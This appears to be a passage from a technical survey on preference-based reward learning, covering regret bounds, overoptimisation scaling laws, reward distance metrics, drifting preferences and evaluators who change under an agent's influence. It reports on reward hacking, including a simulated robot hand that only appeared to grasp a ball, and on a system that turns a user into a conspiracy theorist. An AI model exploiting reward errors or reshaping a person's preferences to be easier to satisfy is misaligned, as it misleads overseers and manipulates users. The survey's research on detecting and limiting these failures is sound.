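Evaluators don't have to give a reason for every comparison. In a two-task experiment with numerical states, the strict version scored 82.0% on the picking-up task when all the comparisons had reasons and 78.3% when a quarter of them did. The looser version did better than the strict one when different comparisons had different reasons. In one such test, the background colour indicated the preferred trajectory during training, and the experimenters then swapped the colours. Accuracy on a pushing task was 79.3% with the looser version, 71.3% with the strict one and 36.7% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

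The learned features also partly transferred to a new task. After training on three robot tasks, the strict version correctly predicted 66.3% of comparisons on a fourth, compared with 54.7% without reasons. A program generated all the comparisons and reasons, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when reasons are vague, incomplete or wrong.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons from human evaluators, who chose between routes for a simulated off-road robot and selected reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A network learned to predict the preferences and the reasons from predefined features, including progress towards the goal and distance from obstacles. Predicting the reasons encourages the network to represent the relevant features but,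 unlike the previous method, doesn't force the utility to rely on them.

The robot reached its goal without a collision 77.5% of the time when it trained on the learned reward together with a handwritten one, and 67.5% of the time with the handwritten reward alone. This comparison measures the effect of all the human feedback, so we can't tell from it how much the reasons contributed. A reason can help only if the reward model's input includes what the reason refers to. An evaluator could explain that the feeding robot had spilled the food, but if the input didn't include the food, the model would have no feature to connect with the explanation.

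## Does a small error in the utility guarantee a good policy?

Even with good features and many comparisons, a learned utility will usually differ from the true reward by more than a harmless rescaling or shaping term. A small error on every trajectory still guarantees a good policy, but a small average error does not. To exclude the problems of drift, we assume the learner fits the utility once and then leaves it fixed.

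### A limit on every error

Let R(τ) be the true value of a trajectory, which may depend on its whole history. Let J_R(π) and J_U(π) be the expected true value and the expected learned utility of a policy π. Suppose that U(τ) is within ε of R(τ) for every trajectory. If π\* is the best permitted policy by the true standard and π̂ is the best by the learned utility, the regret of π̂ is

J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π\*) − J_U(π\*)] + [J_U(π\*) − J_U(π̂)] + [J_U(π̂) − J_R(π̂)].

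The first and last brackets are averages of errors, so neither exceeds ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest expected utility. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. If training stops at a policy whose expected utility is η below the maximum, the regret is at most 2ε + η.

The errand example shows that the regret can reach this limit. The constant utility discussed earlier is off by 0.5 on every trajectory, and an agent that maximises it may run both errands at A. Its regret is then 1, twice the error.

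Errors in a per-step utility add up. If each score is within δ of the true reward for that step, the total for an undiscounted 100-step episode can be off by as much as 100δ, so the bound on regret is 200δ.

The proof uses the errors at only two policies. Regret is small if the utility doesn't greatly underestimate the best policy or overestimate the one the agent learns. But the training data may contain few trajectories from either.

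### Why a small average isn't enough

Suppose an agent can choose among three trajectories, and the policy that collected the data produced them in these proportions:

| Trajectory | Share of the data | True value | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Mediocre | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The utility is exactly right except on the rare trajectory, where it is wrong by 10. That trajectory has a probability of 0.001, so the average error is only 0.01. But an agent that maximises the utility chooses that trajectory every time and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 5.

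Comparisons would be unlikely to expose the problem. The utility ranks the worse trajectory higher only when the rare one is paired with the good one, and a learner that draws two trajectories at random gets that pair about once in 1,000 draws.

No single threshold for average error is safe in every problem, unless something else limits the size of individual errors. If a bad trajectory has probability p in the data and is worth L less than the best one, raising its score by slightly more than L makes it optimal and adds slightly more than pL to the average error. In the example, an average error just above 0.005 is enough to cause a regret of 5. If the rare trajectory had a probability of one in a million, an average error just above 0.000005 would be enough.

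To guarantee a small error for every policy, the data must also cover all the behaviour an optimiser might find, a condition called coverage. If a policy produces no trajectory more than C times as often as the data-collecting policy did, its average error is at most C times the average error in the data. C is 2 for a policy that always chooses the good trajectory and 1,000 for one that always chooses the rare trajectory.

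A cautious learner can give each trajectory the lowest utility that is plausible given the data, so that trajectories with little evidence score low. If this utility never overestimates a policy, the last bracket in the proof is at most zero, and only the underestimate of the best policy matters. The data then need to cover good behaviour, but not every mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) credits Zhu, Jordan and Jiao with proving a result of this kind in 2023. In their linear setting, maximising the ordinary fitted reward can fail, whereas the cautious version succeeds under a coverage condition.

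### How regularisation changes the result

A KL penalty also discourages an agent from choosing trajectories that were rare in the data, provided the reference policy collected that data. In the example, the earlier formula for the optimal policy under this penalty gives the following results, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

| λ | Chance of good trajectory | Chance of rare trajectory | Expected learned utility | Expected true value |
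|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0% | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 72.9% | 0.4% | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 90.4% | 2.2% | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.11 | 3.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 9.89 | 0.11 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned utility keeps rising. But the true value rises only while the agent moves from mediocre to good trajectories, then collapses as the agent moves on to rare ones.

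The penalty doesn't make a small average error safe in general. The agent chooses the good trajectory more often than the rare one only if λ is above about 0.8. If the rare trajectory's utility were 20 instead of 10, λ would have to exceed 2.4, although the average error would still be only 0.02. Making the rare trajectory ten times less likely offsets an increase of only 2.3λ in its utility. The penalty also discourages useful behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces.

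Proofs about training with a KL penalty may cover a different source of error. Li and colleagues prove that when n prompts give adequate coverage of the features, the policy's shortfall on new prompts decreases roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Their theorem assumes that training uses the true rewards, so it bounds the harm from having too few prompts but not from having learned the wrong utility.

### Measuring overoptimisation

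In language models, the rise and fall in the table is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing the human evaluator with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each prompt, they scored two responses with the gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised responses against one of these smaller models and recorded the gold score, which they could calculate exactly.

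They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its initial value, approximately followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

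The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly errors undo it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero improvement at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

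Larger reward models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't produce a better score at a given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

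Random noise alone does not explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose learned score is 2 above average then has an expected true score 1 above average. Half of the expected gain in the learned score is noise, but more selection never lowers the expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the lengths in the training data but stop being better at some greater length.

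These experiments used GPT-3 models, with a fixed gold model standing in for people. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic design with newer models, including a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

They asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons M. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt, the expected improvement is at most

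σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If K is too small, the developer doesn't use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation can't increase the true reward and may exploit errors.

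A linear function of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured peaks when labels had no errors, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The evidence that the peaks grow slowly is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well with error-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the larger models with error-free labels, the square-root version fitted significantly better. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting that imitates training with a KL penalty, so they don't show whether the same formula holds when reinforcement learning changes the model.

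### Reward hacking

In these experiments, the learned utility rises while the true value falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. A learned or handwritten reward that stands in for the true one is a proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) but J_U(π) < J_U(π′).

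Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One may still treat two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns a proxy reward of 2, compared with 1 for cleaning only the kitchen. The owner prefers the clean kitchen, because its true reward is 3 and the other two rooms total 2.5. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though both rewards have the same optimal policy of cleaning every room. A robot that never reaches that optimum could earn less true reward as its proxy reward rises. If the kitchen's true reward were 2, the proxy would be unhackable on policies that make a definite choice about each room.

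Allowing random choices makes the condition far stricter. Suppose cleaning each room is really worth 1, and the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but 0 for the kitchen. Without random choices, this pair is unhackable. But now compare a robot that cleans the attic with 10% probability and otherwise does nothing to one that always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, at 0.1 versus 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1.

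Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set contains all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. Suppose policies may remember the past, and both rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy. An agent can follow the best policy with probability q and the worst otherwise. For any other policy π, some q gives this mixture the same value as π under the true reward, and some q does so under the proxy. If these two q's differ, a mixture with q halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. To avoid such a reversal, the two q's must be equal for every π, so the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

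Unhackability on all policies is thus almost the same as the strongest requirement discussed at the start, that the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. Considering only policies within a fixed distance of the optimum doesn't help, because these still include a continuous range of mixtures. But on a finite set of policies, a nontrivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, as long as the policies don't all produce the same behaviour.

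The definition counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strict, and point out that training is unlikely to discover complex behaviour with a low proxy reward, even if its true reward is high. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true values differ by less than some margin. A utility within ε of the truth on every trajectory meets this weaker condition with a margin of 2ε, by the same proof. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the original definition too restrictive, and argues for setting a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred instead.

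### Testing a learned utility

The easiest test to run is accuracy on comparisons held out from training. It can detect a utility that has memorised its training data, but it covers only the kinds of trajectories in the test set. It also doesn't measure the sizes of the differences in utility between trajectories, which matter when outcomes are random. The robot-reaching task showed that a reward model can do very well on this test and still produce a policy that usually fails.

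When the true reward is available, as it is in many simulations, researchers can compare the learned utility with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is misleading because doubling a reward can produce a large difference without affecting any choice. A very small reward also differs little from its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

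R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from chosen distributions. This removes potential shaping. If ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ignores positive scaling. It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

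Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimal policies, even if the transition probabilities change. But because EPIC draws states independently, it can pair states that never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such pairs fall outside the learned reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, which takes the environment's transitions into account, but it doesn't prove a bound on regret.

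In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) find another weakness in EPIC. Its regret bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. A regret that is small relative to the reward function may then be most of the difference between the best and worst returns. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One version does this by replacing the reward for each action with the action's advantage A^π(s, a), defined earlier, for any fixed policy π. The method then divides each resulting reward function by its overall size and measures the distance d between them.

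For a given environment, some constant c makes the following true for every pair of rewards. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ c · d · (highest J_R − lowest J_R).

The worst such loss also has a lower bound of the same form, so the worst-case loss is small relative to the range of possible returns if and only if the distance is small. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

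*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of this distance that runs from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking. With Euclidean distance, two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. Two rewards can be far apart and still have the same optimal policy. In the earlier example, replacing action rewards of 10, 6 and 0 with 10, −50 and 9.9 preserved the optimal policy, but the two sets of rewards are about 0.75 apart on this scale if π chooses uniformly at random.

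In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the regret of optimal policies, DARD had 0.782, and the comparable STARC distance had 0.856. Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, sampling gave a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. The negated reward was further away, at 1.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the estimates were still useful for ranking candidates.

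None of these distances helps if nobody can write down the true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, requires only an evaluator's comparisons. It is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and evaluator rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the evaluator. It ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so the errand utility that predicted 75% of answers scores 0.5. It can therefore miss the same errors as a held-out test.

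The coefficient can still help people who design rewards by hand. In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. When the six who saw the coefficient designed the reward, the trained agents landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

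Muslimani and colleagues also turn a smooth version of the coefficient into a training loss. They prove that, in a limiting case, wrong labels don't change the loss's best solution as long as each pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. But in that limit the loss depends only on which trajectory scores higher, so it ignores what an evaluator's mistakes can reveal about the size of the gaps between trajectories.

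The most direct test is to train a new policy on the learned utility and judge it by the true reward. This can reveal an exploit like the rare trajectory, which a held-out test would probably miss. But training takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from poor training rather than a bad utility. A good result doesn't guarantee safety, because a stronger optimiser may later find an exploit that the first one missed. Gleave and colleagues add that the test covers only the environment where it is run. If people judge the policy, it may succeed by looking good to them. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

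Developers can also watch for unusual behaviour during training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model were represented differently inside it from the initial language model's responses. They measure the severity of this exploitation by the proportion of responses that a statistical test flags as outliers, for example at the 1% level. Developers can use a rise in this proportion to decide when to stop training. But the test would miss an exploit that resembles ordinary responses, and it might flag a valuable new kind of response.

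### Repairing a reward with preferences

When a test reveals an exploit, the developer may not need to learn a new utility from scratch. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a handwritten proxy and learn a correction g:

new reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′).

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward, and an evaluator compares the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. The method then refits g and repeats the process. In the three-trajectory example, the agent would choose the rare trajectory straight away, so comparisons with the reference policy's good trajectories would expose the error. Only about 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would expose it.

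The loss used to fit g combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss with two penalties. The first penalises corrections to either trajectory in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The second penalises corrections to only the preferred trajectory in pairs that the proxy ranked incorrectly. The method therefore tends to lower the score of the bad trajectory instead of raising that of the good one. This suits proxies that overrate some behaviour, which is the most common cause of reward hacking according to the paper. Both penalties weaken over successive rounds, in case the proxy has other faults.

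On benchmarks designed to induce reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the proxy. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies. A program generated the preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, so these results don't show how well the method works with human judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment where the true return is linear in known trajectory features, a variant with extra exploration has the same bound on total regret as an earlier method, up to a constant factor. The extra exploration matters because comparing the current policy with a single reference policy may never reveal a better option that neither tries.

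## What should the utility track when the true standard changes?

The regret bounds in the last section compare a policy with the best policy under a fixed standard. If the standard changes, the best policy can change too. What the utility should then track depends on whether the standard changes on a schedule, in response to outside events, or in response to the agent itself.

### Rewards that follow a timetable

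Suppose an agent runs two errands, one before noon and one after. An errand at A is worth 0.5 only if it comes first, because A closes at noon, and an errand at B is worth 0.5 only if it comes second, because B opens at noon. AB is then worth 1, AA and BB are worth 0.5 each, and BA is worth 0. The value of the second errand doesn't depend on where the agent went first, so this reward is non-stationary but not history-dependent.

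If the state doesn't record which errand is next, a per-step utility can assign only two scores, u(A) and u(B). AB and BA both total u(A) + u(B), so the best and worst trajectories always get the same score. If the evaluator compares all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all four trajectories the same score.

Adding the step number to the state solves the problem. The utility can then give 0.5 to A on the first errand, 0.5 to B on the second and 0 otherwise, which matches the true reward exactly. The policy needs the step number too. An agent that knows which errand is next can earn 1, but one with no memory and no step number earns 0.5 on average however it chooses, as in the random-errand example.

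Theorists often build this clock into their models. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives each step h of an episode its own reward function r_h(s, a). Including h in the state makes the reward stationary again, so the survey's criterion applies as before. A clock is simpler than the memories discussed earlier because it records nothing about what the agent did. But it increases the number of scores to learn, by a factor of 100 for a 100-step episode if neighbouring steps aren't assumed to have similar rewards.

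The clock also has to measure the time that matters to the evaluator. If the courier who earns double before noon starts work at a different hour each day, you can't tell from the step number whether noon has passed, so the state needs to include the time of day. Short clips also need time stamps, because a clip of an errand at A is worth 0.5 or 0 depending on when the errand took place.

### Regret against a moving target

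Outside events can change a standard unpredictably. Suppose an evaluator wants an errand done at A for 500 episodes and at B for the next 500. The right place is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An agent that always goes to A earns 500, as much as any fixed policy can. By the usual measure it has no regret, even though it fails in every episode after the switch.

Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each episode instead. Let J_m(π) be the expected return of policy π by the standard that applies in episode m, let π_m\* be the best policy by that standard, and let π_m be the policy the agent uses. Dynamic regret is then

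[J₁(π₁\*) − J₁(π₁)] + [J₂(π₂\*) − J₂(π₂)] + …

The agent that always goes to A has a dynamic regret of 500.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the standard changes arbitrarily in every episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a bound requires assumptions about how often and how much the world changes. The usual assumption is a variation budget, a limit Δ on the sum of the changes from each episode to the next. A reward that jumps by 1 in a single episode uses as much of the budget as one that rises by 0.01 in each of 100 episodes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward depend on the step and the episode, so its model covers both timetables and drift.

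*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a limit on what any learner can achieve. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action whose expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the weights drift. If the number of rounds T is at least d, every learner's dynamic regret is, in the worst case, at least of order

d^(2/3) · Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The proof divides the rounds into blocks of length H and gives each block new weights that are hard to learn. The learner loses at least on the order of d√H in each of the T/H blocks, or dT/√H in total. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but they also use more of the variation budget. The shortest length the budget allows is about (dT/Δ)^(2/3), and substituting it gives the bound.

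For a fixed d, the average regret per round is of order (Δ/T)^(1/3). It shrinks to zero only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and to halve it, the change per round must fall by a factor of eight. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) finds the same dependence on Δ and T in reinforcement learning. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) obtains this dependence even when the rewards are fixed and only the transition probabilities change.

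Algorithms can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than T, but the simplest guarantees require knowing the budget in advance. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) first assumes that the learner knows Δ or an upper bound on it, then describes an extension that drops this assumption. Most of this theory concerns learners that know what they are optimising. Methods for recovering a hidden, drifting objective from behaviour are less developed, according to *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025).

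### How quickly to forget

A learner that relies on comparisons has to decide how long to keep old answers. Suppose the evaluator compares A and B once per episode and never errs. After 500 answers in favour of A, they switch to B. If the learner fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the data, k answers in favour of B give

U(A) − U(B) = log(500 / k).

After 100 new answers, the utility still favours A by 1.6. Under the fitted model, the new answers count as errors, which the evaluator makes 17% of the time. The learner needs 500 new answers to reach a tie. Until then, an agent that follows the utility goes to the wrong place, so its dynamic regret is about 500.

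If the learner uses only the latest 100 answers, it reaches a tie after 50 new ones. It can also keep every answer but give older ones less weight. If each answer's weight falls by 1% whenever a new one arrives, the utility ranks B higher after 69 new answers. If the weight falls by 5%, the change takes 14 new answers.

Forgetting answers quickly makes the estimated utility less reliable when evaluators make mistakes. Suppose the evaluator's standard stays the same, but they choose the better option only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 0.41. The table shows how often a majority of the answers in the window favours the worse option. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the estimated gap.

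| Answers in the window | New answers needed for a tie after an error-free switch | Chance of favouring the worse option | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.7% | 0.20 |
| 500 | 250 | A few in a million | 0.09 |

A window of 10 also has a 20% chance of producing a tie. Even when a short window ranks the options correctly, it estimates the gap between them poorly, which matters when outcomes are random or training includes a KL penalty.

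A rough calculation connects this trade-off to the lower bound. With a window of n answers, the error from noise is of order 1/√n. If the standard drifts steadily by Δ/T per round, the error from outdated answers is of order nΔ/T. The two errors are equal when n is about (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then about (Δ/T)^(1/3), the same rate as in the bound. The best window is longer when the standard drifts more slowly, but the learner may not know the drift rate.

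### Discounting old preferences

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply gradual forgetting to language models. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ and solves it for the utility:

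r(x, a) = λ log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt x, so it cancels when two responses are compared. If the evaluator prefers a to a′, the difference in utility is

h = λ log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − λ log(π(a′ | x) / π_ref(a′ | x)).

DPO trains the language model to minimise the sum of ℓ(h) over all comparisons, where ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The model's own probabilities therefore serve as the utility.

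In non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, the utility r(x, a, t) can change with time, and the aim is to find the utility at the present time T. A comparison from time t contributes

β^(T − 1 − t) · ℓ(h)

to the loss, where β is between 0 and 1. This discount applies to old answers and has nothing to do with the discount factor γ for later rewards. With β = 0.95, an answer from 50 time steps before the latest one has about 8% of its weight. As β approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

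Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from the normalising term. They make three main assumptions:

- The optimal parameters move by a total distance of at most Δ, and Δ is known.
- The reference policy produces responses that vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Each past time step has a limited number of comparisons, and at least some minimum number.

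If β = 1 − √(Δ/(dT)), the final policy's expected reward by the present standard falls short of the optimal policy's by at most order

d · Δ^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons. For a fixed Δ, halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard results without drift decrease as n^(−1/2), so they need only four times as many. Because n grows in proportion to T, the bound shrinks to zero only if the total drift grows more slowly than √T. It also covers only the policy at time T, whereas dynamic regret adds up the losses along the way.

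In a small simulation, the optimal parameters stayed fixed for 33 time steps, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO and a sliding window both predicted current preferences much better than ordinary DPO. NS-DPO scored above 80% for every β from 0.5 to 0.97. The parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1, and the theorem's formula gives a β of about 0.94 for that distance. The best window covered the last 33 steps, when preferences were stable. Longer windows included conflicting answers. A window of 10 steps reached similar accuracy to the best one but trained more slowly.

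They also trained a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with simulated drift. In one, the preferences shifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. In another, the labels came from one reward model before a certain date and another afterwards. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and affected most of the comparisons. Without drift, it matched ordinary DPO.

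Adding the time step to the prompt made no significant difference, although a clock solved the errand problem. This is probably because the errand timetable repeats in every episode, whereas here the model has no training examples from the time step on which it is tested. It would have to work out the trend and extend it.

The results don't show how well the method handles real changes in people's preferences. Programs generated the drift, and on one dataset the researchers used the known date of the change to set β. They tested how accurately the model predicted preferences, but not the quality of its responses. The model also stays fixed after training, so it can become outdated again after release.

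Later methods relax some of these restrictions. *ATLAS* (2026) updates the reference policy during training. In a simplified setting with drifting linear utilities, its analysis suggests that regular updates can keep dynamic regret growing more slowly than time, while a fixed reference policy can cause an error that grows linearly with time. The proof doesn't cover the rule ATLAS uses in practice to accept or reject an update. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) handles changes within a single conversation by varying over time how strongly the policy is pulled towards the reference model.

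### Forgetting only what has changed

Sliding windows and discounting discard old feedback even when it is still correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) points out that someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares about accuracy. A learner that forgets everything has to learn the preference for accuracy again.

Their method chooses among responses from several language models and learns from the user's rating of the chosen one. For each response, it predicts a rating and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction from the amount of data on similar responses. It then chooses the response with the highest value of

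predicted rating + c · e · uncertainty,

where c is a constant and e is a running average of the prediction errors for that user. When predictions are accurate, the method simply picks the response with the highest predicted rating. When they are poor, it tries responses it knows less about.

In earlier methods of this kind, uncertainty only decreases as data accumulate. PEARL also raises uncertainty when its error on a response exceeds the user's running average, but only for that response's combination of features. The increase is proportional to the square of the error, and uncertainty cannot rise above its level before any data.

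Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the best predicted response, and 3 to 10 points higher than window and discounting methods. A model that received no further updates did worse than random choice. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always choosing the best predicted response.

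### Drift or noise?

All these methods have to distinguish changes of mind from mistakes when answers contradict each other. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people to compare hypothetical patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Each comparison listed eight facts about both patients, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants judged 60 pairs per session. Six appeared twice in every session, in varying order and layout so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

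On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Models fitted separately to each session agreed less as the time between sessions increased. Simple models had error rates 5–16% higher when predicting the answers of unstable participants than those of stable ones, and the errors for the unstable group grew over time.

Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection but ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Repeated questions can help, because contradictions within one session give an estimate of how often a person errs. If the person contradicts themselves more often between sessions than within one, their standard has probably changed. But choices alone are poor evidence of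 whether the change came from reflection, since someone who simplifies their rule might be thinking more clearly or just getting bored.

### When the agent changes the evaluator

An agent can also change the evaluator's standard through its own behaviour. Tracking the latest preferences can then make matters worse, because a learner with a short window quickly adopts whatever preferences the agent has created. Dynamic regret doesn't reveal the problem, because it compares the agent with the best policy by the evaluator's current standard. An agent that makes people easier to please can therefore have very low dynamic regret.

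*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, models this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Alongside the state s, it includes θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The agent's action can affect both s and θ, according to the transition probabilities

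P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the whole episode, even if the person's cognitive state changes along the way. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, the problem is normatively ambiguous, meaning someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The first theory he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one is then worth 100. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him any. Afterwards, he would want it to show them all the time, so no policy is optimal for both versions of Bob.

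Adding θ to the state makes the reward Markov, but the designer still has to choose a reward for each combination of s, θ and action. If the designer uses R_θ, Bob's current self always judges the current step, but the designer could equally well use the reward function Bob started with. Carroll and colleagues represent this choice as a utility over trajectories that include θ, and they compare eight candidates.

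| Objective | How it judges behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Often rewards influence that makes the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The whole trajectory by the preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The whole trajectory by the preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
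| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on the natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | Can reward influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
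| Privileged reward | The whole trajectory by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral judgement, and can still lead the person away from those preferences |
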